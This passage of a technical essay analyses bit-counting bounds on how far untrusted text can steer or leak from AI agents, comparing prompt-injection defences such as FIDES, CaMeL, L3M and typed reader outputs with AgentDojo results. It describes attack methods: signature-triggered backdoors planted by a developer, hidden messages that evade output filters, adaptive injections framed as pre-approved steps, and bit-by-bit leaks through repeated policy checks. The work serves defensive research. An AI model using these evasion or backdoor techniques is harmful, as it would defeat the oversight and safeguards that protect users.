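The 2^b bound is a special case of a bound on max-divergence. Let Q be the system's normal behaviour and P its behaviour under attack. If the max-divergence of P from Q is k bits, then P(x) is at most 2^k × Q(x) for every outcome x. Adding this up over all the harmful outcomes gives

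P(harm) ≤ 2^k × Q(harm).

An attacker who picks one of 2^b messages sends any given message with probability at most 1, while a random choice sends it with probability 1/2^b. The attacker can therefore make an event at most 2^b times as likely as it would be under a random choice, which is what it means to stay within b bits of that choice. With three bits, an event that has a one-in-a-million chance under a random choice can rise to at most eight in a million.

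KL divergence averages the logarithm of P/Q instead of taking its maximum. To see what a limit of k bits then allows, let q be the normal chance of harm and a the chance under attack. By the data-processing inequality, sorting all outcomes into "harm" and "no harm" can't increase the divergence, so

a × log2(a/q) + (1 − a) × log2((1 − a)/(1 − q)) ≤ k.

The left side equals a × log2(1/q), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability a. That entropy is at most one bit, so

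a ≤ (k + 1)/log2(1/q).

*Learners that Use Little Information* (2017) proves this as a lemma to show that a learning algorithm that retains few bits about its training data can't overfit badly. For three bits and a one-in-a-million event, the lemma gives 4/19.9, or about 20%. Solving the longer inequality exactly gives 18.5%.

An attack can reach that figure of three bits by forcing the harmful outcome 18.5% of the time and leaving the system's other behaviour unchanged. The harmful outcome becomes 185,000 times as likely, which counts for 17.5 bits, but its weight in the average is only 0.185. The other outcomes become slightly less likely, which brings the average down to three bits.

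If the defender measures the KL divergence in the other direction, of normal behaviour from attacked behaviour, the guarantee almost disappears. This direction averages over normal outcomes, which rarely include the harmful one, so a limit of three bits requires only that about an eighth of the harmless behaviour remains.

| What the three-bit limit applies to | Highest chance of an event that is normally one in a million |
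|---|---|
| Max-divergence of attacked from normal behaviour | 0.0008% |
| KL divergence of attacked from normal behaviour | 18.5% |
| KL divergence of normal from attacked behaviour | 87.5% |

Developers meet the same problem when they train language models on human ratings. They often penalise the KL divergence from the original model, to keep the trained model from learning odd behaviour that happens to score well. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that this penalty can fail when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that errors become rarer too slowly as they get larger. Raising the probability of a reply from one in a trillion to one in a thousand adds less than 0.03 bits of divergence. If the reward for that reply is wrong by a huge amount, the average reward rises sharply while the model becomes no more useful. Training does not always produce this result, and a bounded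 reward prevents it. A cap on losses helps a defender in the same way. If no single event can cost more than $100, an 18.5% chance of harm means an expected loss of at most $18.50.

Strict limits on max-divergence are hard to achieve, so theorists often allow exceptions. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, add an allowance β to the right-hand side of the bound above, like the one in differential privacy. The Gaussian noise of randomized smoothing needs such an allowance because the ratio of probabilities has no upper limit in its tails. For rare harms, the allowance can matter more than the bits. If k is three bits and β is one in a thousand, the probability of a one-in-a-million event can rise to about 0.1%, nearly all of it from β.

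Allowances also make it risky to add up the limits of several stages. Rogers and colleagues constructed two algorithms. The first has only a few possible outputs, and the second satisfies differential privacy with a small allowance. Run in that order, they together reveal the entire dataset.

### Why an average misjudges a single try

Researchers who measured how much programs leak about secrets had the same problem. Most used mutual information until Smith (2009) argued in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* that it gives poor guarantees against an attacker who needs only one correct guess. Aarhus University's course slides, *Quantitative security* (2025), still use Smith's two programs to teach the argument. Here are the two programs, with a random 64-bit number as the secret.

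| What the program reveals | Mutual information | Chance of guessing the secret in one try | Leak by Smith's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole secret if it is a multiple of 8, otherwise just the number 1 | 8.2 bits | Just over 1/8 | About 61 bits |
| The last 9 bits of the secret | 9 bits | 1 in 2^55 | 9 bits |

The second program is slightly worse as measured by mutual information, although the first reveals the entire secret one time in eight. Fano's inequality doesn't solve this problem, because the bound it gives can be loose. For a program that reveals 5 bits of a 32-bit secret, it guarantees only that a guess fails at least 81% of the time, while the true figure is above 99.9999%.

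Smith proposed starting from the quantity that matters, the probability of guessing the secret in one try, and called it vulnerability. Min-entropy is the negative base-2 logarithm of vulnerability, and the leak is how much min-entropy drops when the attacker sees the output. If the secret is uniformly random and the program is deterministic, the leak is exactly the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs. The attacker can choose one guess for each output, and each guess is right for one secret. With N outputs, the chance of success is N times that of a blind guess, so a program with 2^b possible outputs reaches the 2^b bound exactly.

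The distinction also applies to control. Suppose an attacker knows the 20-bit code that makes a remote machine release funds, but can reach the machine only through one of two gates. The first gate always passes 3 bits, and the machine fills in the other 17 at random. The second blocks the message 85% of the time and otherwise passes all 20 bits. Both gates have a channel capacity of 3 bits, but the attack succeeds once in 131,072 tries through the first and 15% of the time through the second.

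Min-entropy can also miss important differences between programs, as *Quantitative Security Analysis for Multi-threaded Programs* (2013) points out. The first program in the table reveals the whole secret an eighth of the time and very little otherwise. By Smith's measure, it leaks almost exactly as much as a program that always reveals all but the last three bits, which leaves the attacker with eight possible values every time. Which program is worse depends on what the attacker can do with most of the secret but not all of it.

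### Scoring the attacker's gains

A gain function makes that dependence explicit. It assigns a score, such as a sum of money, to each action the attacker might take in each hidden situation. Guessing a secret exactly is the special case in which a correct guess scores 1 and any other guess scores 0.

One number limits the improvement for every gain function without negative scores. For each output y of the channel, let m(y) be the highest probability that y has in any situation. Now take any action and count its gain only in the cases where y appears. Since y never appears with a probability above m(y), this part of the gain is at most m(y) times the action's overall expected gain, and so at most m(y) times the expected gain of the best action. Adding up over all outputs, an attacker who sees the output can expect at most

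C = the sum of m(y) over all outputs

times what they could expect without it. The logarithm of C is called the min-capacity. With 2^b possible outputs, C is at most 2^b, since no m(y) exceeds 1.

For the gate that usually blocks the message, each of the 1,048,576 codes has an m(y) of 0.15, and "blocked" adds 0.85, so C is about 157,000, or 17.3 bits. Multiplying a chance of one in 1,048,576 by C gives the correct 15%, an increase that was not apparent from the capacity of 3 bits. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (2022) extends the approach to attackers whose gain depends on how probable a correct guess was, and unifies several earlier measures in one definition.

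The 2^b bound on a chosen message generalises in the same way. If random messages cost a company one cent each on average, an attacker who picks one of 1,024 can't raise the expected cost above $10.24. Here too the losses must not be negative, because a profit on one message could offset a large loss on another in the average.

### From keeping secrets to preventing actions

The bounds on max-divergence and KL divergence hold for any two probability distributions, so they apply to control without change. Smith's theorem and the gain-function bound are about secrecy, where the attacker reads the channel's output. In control, the attacker writes the input, and the system reads the output and acts on it. The gain-function bound still holds if we treat what the attacker knows as the hidden situation and let the system choose the action. The bound covers even a system that tries its best to help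 the attacker, so a real system can do no more harm than that.

However, the starting point is much less favourable to the defender than it is with a secret. Choosing a random 64-bit secret guarantees that a blind guess has only a 1 in 2^64 chance of success. In the control version, the bound multiplies the gain from the single action that helps the attacker most on average. If emptying the account helps the attacker in every situation, that gain is already at its maximum, so multiplying it gives the defender no useful limit. The defender has to use the system's actual rate of harm under random messages instead, and nothing guarantees that this rate is small.

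Counting outcomes also treats them all as equally dangerous. *Attacker Control and Bug Prioritization* (Lacombe and Bardin, 2025) makes this objection to channel capacity, which Newsome and colleagues used to measure an attacker's control over ordinary software. It describes a program with two bugs, each of which lets an attacker write too much data into a 256-byte block of memory. Both bugs allow 40 sizes, or 5.3 bits. With the first, the program tries to write nearly 2^64 bytes and crashes. The second allows sizes from 257 to 296 bytes, so the attacker can overwrite up to 40 bytes beyond the block and take over the program.

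Lacombe and Bardin's remedy is to weight each possible value by how dangerous it is and add up the weights. The 2^b bound already contains such a sum. If each message's weight is its chance of causing harm, the weights add up to 2^b × p. The number of messages therefore matters only through the harm they can do, and removing one dangerous message helps more than removing a thousand harmless ones. They found that their approach could tell apart real vulnerabilities that simpler measures of control could not, and it exposed an error in an earlier human assessment, although the weights still come from human judgment.

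### When safety depends on the cost of the search

All these bounds are information-theoretic, so they hold even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. Most cryptographic guarantees are weaker because they depend on certain problems being too hard for attackers to solve in practice.

A digital signature is a string that someone computes with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. Suppose an assistant makes a payment only if the instruction carries a valid 512-bit signature. An attacker who can submit any string has 512 bits, and a valid signature exists for every payment, so the 2^b bound doesn't rule out any payment. An attacker with unlimited computing power could find a valid signature by trying every string. The payment is still safe as long as nobody can forge signatures in a realistic amount of time.

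In principle, signatures could also make a classifier robust. Whoever labels a picture could hide a signed copy of the label in it, with enough redundancy that even a damaged copy would narrow the label to a short list of candidates. Only the genuine label on the list would have a valid signature, so to change the classifier's answer, an attacker would have to forge a signature for a different label. This would work only for pictures from a trusted source, because ordinary photographs contain no such signatures.

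A dishonest developer could use the same lock against a model's users. If the model misbehaves only when an input carries a signature made with the developer's key, a tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to see the misbehaviour. Billions of random tests would find nothing, yet the developer could trigger the behaviour at will. A limit on bits helps here because a ten-bit message is too short to hold a 512-bit signature, and any ten-bit trigger that works reliably would turn up about once in every 1,024 random tests.

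Attacks on language models are much easier to find than forged cryptographic signatures. The 660,000 queries that Davies and colleagues needed are very few compared with the roughly 10^38 tries needed to guess a 128-bit key. Designers of signatures make sure that a nearly correct forgery looks no better than a random one, so an attacker can't improve it step by step, but someone attacking a neural network can usually tell which changes help. A signature for one payment is also useless for any other, while a jailbreak text often works on new requests.

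*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (Villa, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) adapts the way cryptographers define security. It starts with a rule for whether a result is acceptable for a given prompt and context. It then lists what the attacker may do, such as see the model, query it, alter its training data or insert text into its context. The attacker wins by producing an unacceptable result, except in trivial ways such as training the model on a falsehood and then asking about it. The attacker's advantage is the chance of winning minus the failure rate allowed without an attack. If the allowed rate is 1% and an attacker can raise failures to 3%, the advantage is two percentage points. A system is secure if no efficient attacker has an advantage above a set limit.

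Because the advantage is a difference rather than a ratio, the limit has to be tiny to protect against rare disasters. An advantage of 1% could make a one-in-a-million failure 10,000 times as likely. "Efficient" also needs a concrete meaning. In cryptography it usually means that the attacker's running time grows no faster than some power of the key length, but a finished language model has no key to lengthen. The definitions make security claims comparable, but they don't provide a model that is secure under them.

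A tiny limit can also be too strict. Villa and colleagues argue that a standard cryptographic definition of confidentiality for training data conflicts with usefulness, because it doesn't allow a model to depend noticeably on any single example. Suppose a classifier learns from 1,000 pictures of cats and dogs, and changing one example shifts the probability of any result by at most one in a million. Reversing all 1,000 labels then shifts it by at most one in a thousand, so the classifier can't have learned to tell cats from dogs.

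They also prove a result for systems in which one model proposes answers and a second, the filter, accepts or rejects them. If each model is secure for its own task, the combination is secure for both. Because "accept" lets through a reply of any length, the filter has to withstand attack, and Villa and colleagues expect it to be about as complex as the model it checks.

Their expectation is based partly on an earlier proof that some harmful outputs get past every efficient filter. In that proof, an altered model hides a secret message in replies that the filter can't distinguish from ordinary ones, and the replies count as harmful because someone else can decode the message. Villa and colleagues object that the construction changes the definition of harm along with the model, and that a model which sends such messages would fail their test for acceptable behaviour even without an attacker.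 The proof also requires that the filter can't decode the message as the recipient can, because a filter that recognised every harmful output would reject them all. A limit on the size of the reply doesn't depend on what the filter can recognise. A ten-bit reply can't contain a 128-bit message of the sender's choice, however well hidden, but a few paragraphs of ordinary text can easily hold one.

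## Can a system let untrusted text pass only a few bits?

An assistant that handles email usually puts each message in the same prompt as the user's request, so an attacker who writes a message of 1,000 tokens can send the model 16,000 bits. A designer can cut this to a few bits by dividing the work between two models. One has the tools but never reads untrusted text. The other reads the text but has no tools, and may return only a yes or no, a choice from a list, or a number. An attacker who takes over the second model can still send only one of those answers. The designer can calculate this limit by counting the possible answers, without the estimate of the model's sensitivity that Geometric Information Flow uses.

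### Two models

The programmer Simon Willison proposed a strict version of this design, the Dual LLM pattern, in 2023. Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) describe the pattern in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. A planner chooses the actions, and a quarantined reader processes untrusted text. The reader's output goes into a variable that the planner can pass on by name but can't read. To summarise an email, for example, the planner calls the reader to write a summary, then has the system display the variable to the user.

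In this strict form, no bits pass from the email to the planner, as long as the planner learns nothing else about the reader's work, such as whether it failed. But the planner then can't base its next step on the text's content. For example, a planner that fixes software bugs would have to guess what to fix, because it couldn't learn anything from the bug report.

### Labels and types in FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a Microsoft system that lets the planner learn a little from untrusted text. FIDES attaches two labels to every piece of data. The integrity label marks it as trusted or untrusted, and the confidentiality label lists who may read it. Data derived from several sources gets the strictest combination of their labels, so one untrusted source makes the result untrusted. Similarly, if Alice, Bob and Carol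 may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text based on both.

Ordinary code, not a language model, checks the labels before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. Another allows sending a message only if every recipient has permission to read its contents.

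If the planner read an untrusted email directly, all its later decisions would count as untrusted, and the first policy would block them. FIDES therefore keeps such text in hidden variables. The planner can query the reader about a variable and specify the form of the answer. The software enforces that form with constrained decoding, which lets a model choose only tokens that fit.

FIDES includes an answer's type in its label and ranks types by how much information they can carry. A Boolean (true or false) ranks below a list of options, which ranks below free text. A policy can then accept an untrusted Boolean as the basis for an action but reject an untrusted string. Costa and colleagues justify this exception by arguing that a Boolean limits the influence of untrusted data to 1 bit.

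In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one. The reader returns a Boolean, which the planner inspects. If it is true, the planner has the reader extract the details into a hidden variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without seeing its contents.

The 1-bit limit applies to the planner's decision whether to create an event, but not to the event itself, because the attacker can influence the details in the hidden variable. An event title of ten freely chosen tokens carries 160 bits. Anyone counting bits therefore has to specify whether they are counting what reaches the planner or what reaches the outside world.

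### Counting the answers in an email assistant

Suppose an assistant sorts a user's inbox. For each email, the planner asks the reader k questions, and the reader answers each one by picking from a list of n options. There are n^k possible sequences of answers. If everything else is fixed, the planner can behave in at most n^k different ways, so the email passes at most

k × log2 n

bits. This holds even if the planner chooses each question in response to the earlier answers. One question with eight options passes at most 3 bits, and five such questions pass at most 15. A free summary of 100 tokens could pass 1,600.

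The designer doesn't fully control the total number of bits, because an attacker can send more emails. If the reader answers one eight-way question about each email, an attacker who sends 100 emails gets 300 bits. If the reader instead sees ten emails at once and returns ten categories, an instruction in one email can change all ten answers, which gives its author 30 bits instead of 3.

Enough short answers can spell out an injected instruction. If the planner asks a hundred times for the next character of a message, with 26 letters and a space as the options, it receives up to 475 bits and may read a complete instruction. FIDES's labels don't prevent this on their own. Combining two labels of the same type gives that type again, so a decision based on a hundred Booleans has the same label as a decision based on one. To limit the total number of bits, a designer would have to add a counter.

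A single free-text field removes the limit on how many bits can pass. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a pipeline in which one agent summarises untrusted content as JSON, a format with named fields, and a second agent with tools acts on the summary. Injected content still got into 63.7% of the summaries. According to the paper, the format keeps such content from triggering actions, but the defence would weaken if attackers could put working instructions into the fields.

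Each bit of an answer can become far more dangerous when the answer selects a tool, even though the number of bits stays the same. Costa and colleagues suggest a list with three options: schedule a meeting, send an out-of-office reply, or forward the email. Choosing among them takes only 1.58 bits, but the 2^b bound in the previous section implies that this small number gives no protection if one option is harmful whenever the attacker selects it. In FIDES, the policy on recipients would still have to stop a harmful forward.

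### What an observer learns from the choice of tool

The choice of tool can also leak secrets. FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which means that for any given sequence of steps, the effect on public data is the same whatever the secret data contain. The steps therefore can't copy a secret into public data, even in processed form. But the guarantee doesn't cover what an observer learns from which steps the assistant took.

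For example, an assistant might call one tool if a private email reports a profit and another if it reports a loss. Anyone who can see which tool it called learns one bit, even if neither call contains a word of the email. Costa and colleagues accept this leak because a stricter rule would block almost every publicly visible action once an assistant had read something secret. Their guarantee also does not cover leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

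A one-bit leak can reveal an entire secret if the system lets it repeat. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies this problem in CaMeL, a related system whose planner writes a program to carry out the task. Whether CaMeL's policy check blocks a program can depend on a secret. When the check blocks a program, a loop outside the checked part of the system lets the planner try again, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

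### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, using its 97 user tasks and 36 injected tasks in four simulated settings: office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. The attacker knew which tools the agent had and planted instructions to use them. The researchers paired each user task with every injected task in the same setting. With GPT-4o and no policies, the attack succeeded in 152 of these pairings against an ordinary planner. It succeeded in 21 against FIDES, whose planner could still choose to open untrusted variables. With policies, it never succeeded against either planner. (AgentDojo itself counted a few successes, which Costa and colleagues rejected after inspection, for example because the policy had blocked the action.)

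The policies therefore provided the security, and FIDES mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under them. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. Its second column gives the share of tasks whose correct steps depend on what the tools return.

| Setting | Steps depend on results | Ordinary planner, no policies | Ordinary planner, policies | FIDES, policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
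| Office work | 5.0% | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 43.8% | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 42.9% | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, the policies cut the ordinary planner's success rate from 84% to 42%, and FIDES raised it to 50%. FIDES did not improve success in Travel because the policies allow most of that setting's tools even after the planner has read untrusted text, and GPT-4o often misused FIDES's variables. Using o1, a stronger model, raised FIDES's success rate in Travel from 41% to 68%. Across all tasks, FIDES with o1 had a success rate 16 percentage points higher than the ordinary planner under the same policies.

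These results don't test the 1-bit limit. Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of the planner they evaluated, because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it.

### Restricted types and endorsed choices

Jacob and colleagues tested agents whose planner sees only typed answers from a reader. The reader may return integers, decimal numbers, Booleans and choices from a list, and they limit how many values it can return at once. They built three agents and wrote one fixed injected text for each. The attacks succeeded 31.7% of the time on a shopping agent, 63.0% on a calendar agent and 98.9% on a bug-fixing agent without the defence, and none succeeded with it.

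The shopping agent's reader gives each product review two scores from 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is. There are 121 possible pairs of scores, so a review can pass at most log2(121) ≈ 6.9 bits. The planner receives only the median scores and the number of reviews, which further reduces the influence of any one review. If nine honest reviews score 8 for support, a tenth can't move the median.

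The bug-fixing agent passes much more. Its reader picks one of 52 bug categories and one of three difficulty levels, then lists suspicious regions of code. Each region has a file number, a first line, a last line and one of eight roles. In a project with 4,096 files of 1,000 lines each, one region takes about 34 bits to specify, so a report with five regions can pass about 177 bits, which is as many as 11 tokens of free text can carry.

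The planner still can't receive a sentence written by the attacker, because these bits only point to existing code. But a false bug report could point to a working password check and classify it as a logic flaw. Jacob and colleagues say their method doesn't prevent this kind of deception. Their general definition also sets no maximum for integers. A large enough integer can encode any text, so limiting the number of bits would require setting a range for every number.

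Garby and colleagues make the exception explicit in the program instead. LLMbda, their small programming language for agents, tracks labels through every operation, including conversations with models and code that models write. The command "endorse" relabels an untrusted value as trusted. In their example, a quarantined model sorts an email into one of n categories. The program checks that the answer is one of those categories, endorses it and uses it as the subject line of a reply. The attacker can pass at most log2 n bits this way, and an auditor can find each exception by searching the code for "endorse".

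They also proved in Lean that endorsing untrusted data can't cause secrets to leak into public data. The theorem doesn't rule out leaks through whether a program finishes.

But endorsement can extend beyond short lists. In tests on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, the planner could endorse payment details it read from a file. The attacker succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs, both on a task to make whatever payment a file specified, after replacing the file's contents.

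### Control and leakage in L3M

*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies bit limits in both directions. L3M is Amazon software for running AI agents. To limit a web page's control over an agent, it can give the page to a new model that has no tools or private data, and ask a question such as whether the page reports a fault in a particular component. L3M accepts only "yes", "no" or "unclear", and treats any other reply, a failure or a timeout as "unclear". Each call gives the page at most log2 3, or 1.58, bits of influence over the agent that acts, as long as the timing reveals nothing more. If the only answers were "yes" and "no", a visible failure would be a third answer that the limit didn't count.

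L3M can limit leakage by separating an agent that holds private source code from a researcher agent with internet access. The private agent sends the researcher a question padded to a fixed length of k bytes. By the data-processing inequality, everything the researcher sends out contains at most 8k bits about the source code, however many searches it runs. The length must be fixed because a variable length would also carry information. The designer must also account for the timing and number of messages, which can carry information too.

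A 64-byte question can leak at most 512 bits, which is a tiny part of a large program but enough for four 128-bit keys. This arrangement also doesn't limit control, because the researcher replies with a free-text summary of what it found, which could still carry instructions from a hostile web page to the private agent.

Eisenach and colleagues also propose, but haven't yet built, a ledger for private data. For each kind of data, it would record how many bytes an agent has read and how many it has sent since. The agent can't have leaked more than the smaller total. If it has read 64 private bytes and then sends two 50-byte requests, it has leaked at most 64 bytes, even though it sent 100.

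A menu can reduce the leak much further. The researcher offers N options, and the private agent replies with the number of one of them. That reply leaks at most log2 N bits (8 bits for 256 options), even if the private agent read an entire codebase to choose.

The next table shows which kind of limit each design provides.

| Design | What it limits | Size of the limit | Tested against attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
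| Boolean answer, Costa and colleagues | Control | 1 bit per answer | No |
| Restricted types, Jacob and colleagues | Control | Depends on the fields | Yes, with fixed texts |
| Endorsed choice from a list, Garby and colleagues | Control | log2 n bits per choice | Not separately |
| Three-word answer, Eisenach and colleagues | Control | 1.58 bits per call | No |
| Padded message, Eisenach and colleagues | Leakage | 8 bits per byte | No |
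| Ledger, Eisenach and colleagues | Leakage | Smaller of bytes read and sent | Not built |

### Attackers who know the defence

Tests with fixed attack texts have misled researchers before. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of twelve defences that try to make a model recognise or resist injected text. Earlier tests of most of these defences showed almost no successful attacks, but attackers who adapted to the defences succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Narisetty and colleagues argue that defences which control an agent's actions from outside the model also need to be tested against attackers who adapt to them.

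Researchers tried an adaptive attack on Progent, a defence that checks every tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. A language model writes these rules and can update them during a task. The attack targeted that model by presenting the harmful action as a routine step that the user had already approved. The agent was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and the researchers ran part of the AgentDojo benchmark three times.

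Without a defence, ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time. Progent reduced this to 4.2%, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the adaptive attack's milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey, so the 2.6% may be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. They used one handwritten template and did not run an automated search for better text. They also work for LaunchSafe, which develops security tools of this kind.

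Progent restricts actions but doesn't limit the number of bits that reach the planner, so the experiment doesn't test typed answers. An adaptive attack on a typed channel would try to make the reader return a particular wrong answer, and none of these designs makes the reader harder to fool. The language-model judges described earlier performed a similar task, returning YES or NO, and many of them accepted a punctuation mark as a correct solution.

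An attacker could also target the labels. If an attacker persuades a user to paste hostile text into a request, the system treats the text as trusted and no limit applies. Narisetty and colleagues also report that FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted.

### Tasks that need the text

How much performance an agent loses with typed answers depends on how well a few fields can replace the text. Two of the agents that Jacob and colleagues built did as well with the defence as without it. The shopping agent completed 21.8% of its tasks without the defence and 22.4% with it, and the calendar agent's rate was 90.0% without it and 91.0% with it. Review scores and lists of free times contained what these planners needed. The bug-fixing agent's success rate fell by about a third, from 68.3% to 45.0%, because the wording of a bug report often explains what the correct behaviour should be.

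Some tasks require an agent to follow instructions in untrusted text, such as several AgentDojo banking tasks that ask it to read a file and carry out the instructions inside. FIDES blocks most of these tasks by design. When Garby and colleagues removed the endorse command from their agent, the share of banking tasks completed fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another, though 16 tasks are too few for a precise estimate. In their tests, CaMeL's success rate with GPT-5.2 fell from 66.7% to 37.5% when its policies were turned on.

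Progent also needed about 15 times as many model calls per task, and the share of tasks the small agent completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%.

Other tasks need an exact value that no list can contain in advance, such as the account number on a new supplier's invoice. For agents that store information between sessions, *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) requires approval instead of limiting bits. The system shows a person or a checking model the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction, and releases the value only if they confirm it. The value can be any length, so the protection depends on whoever confirms it. Narisetty and colleagues warn that an attacker can target a human reviewer's judgment, and that people who receive many such requests grow tired of checking them.
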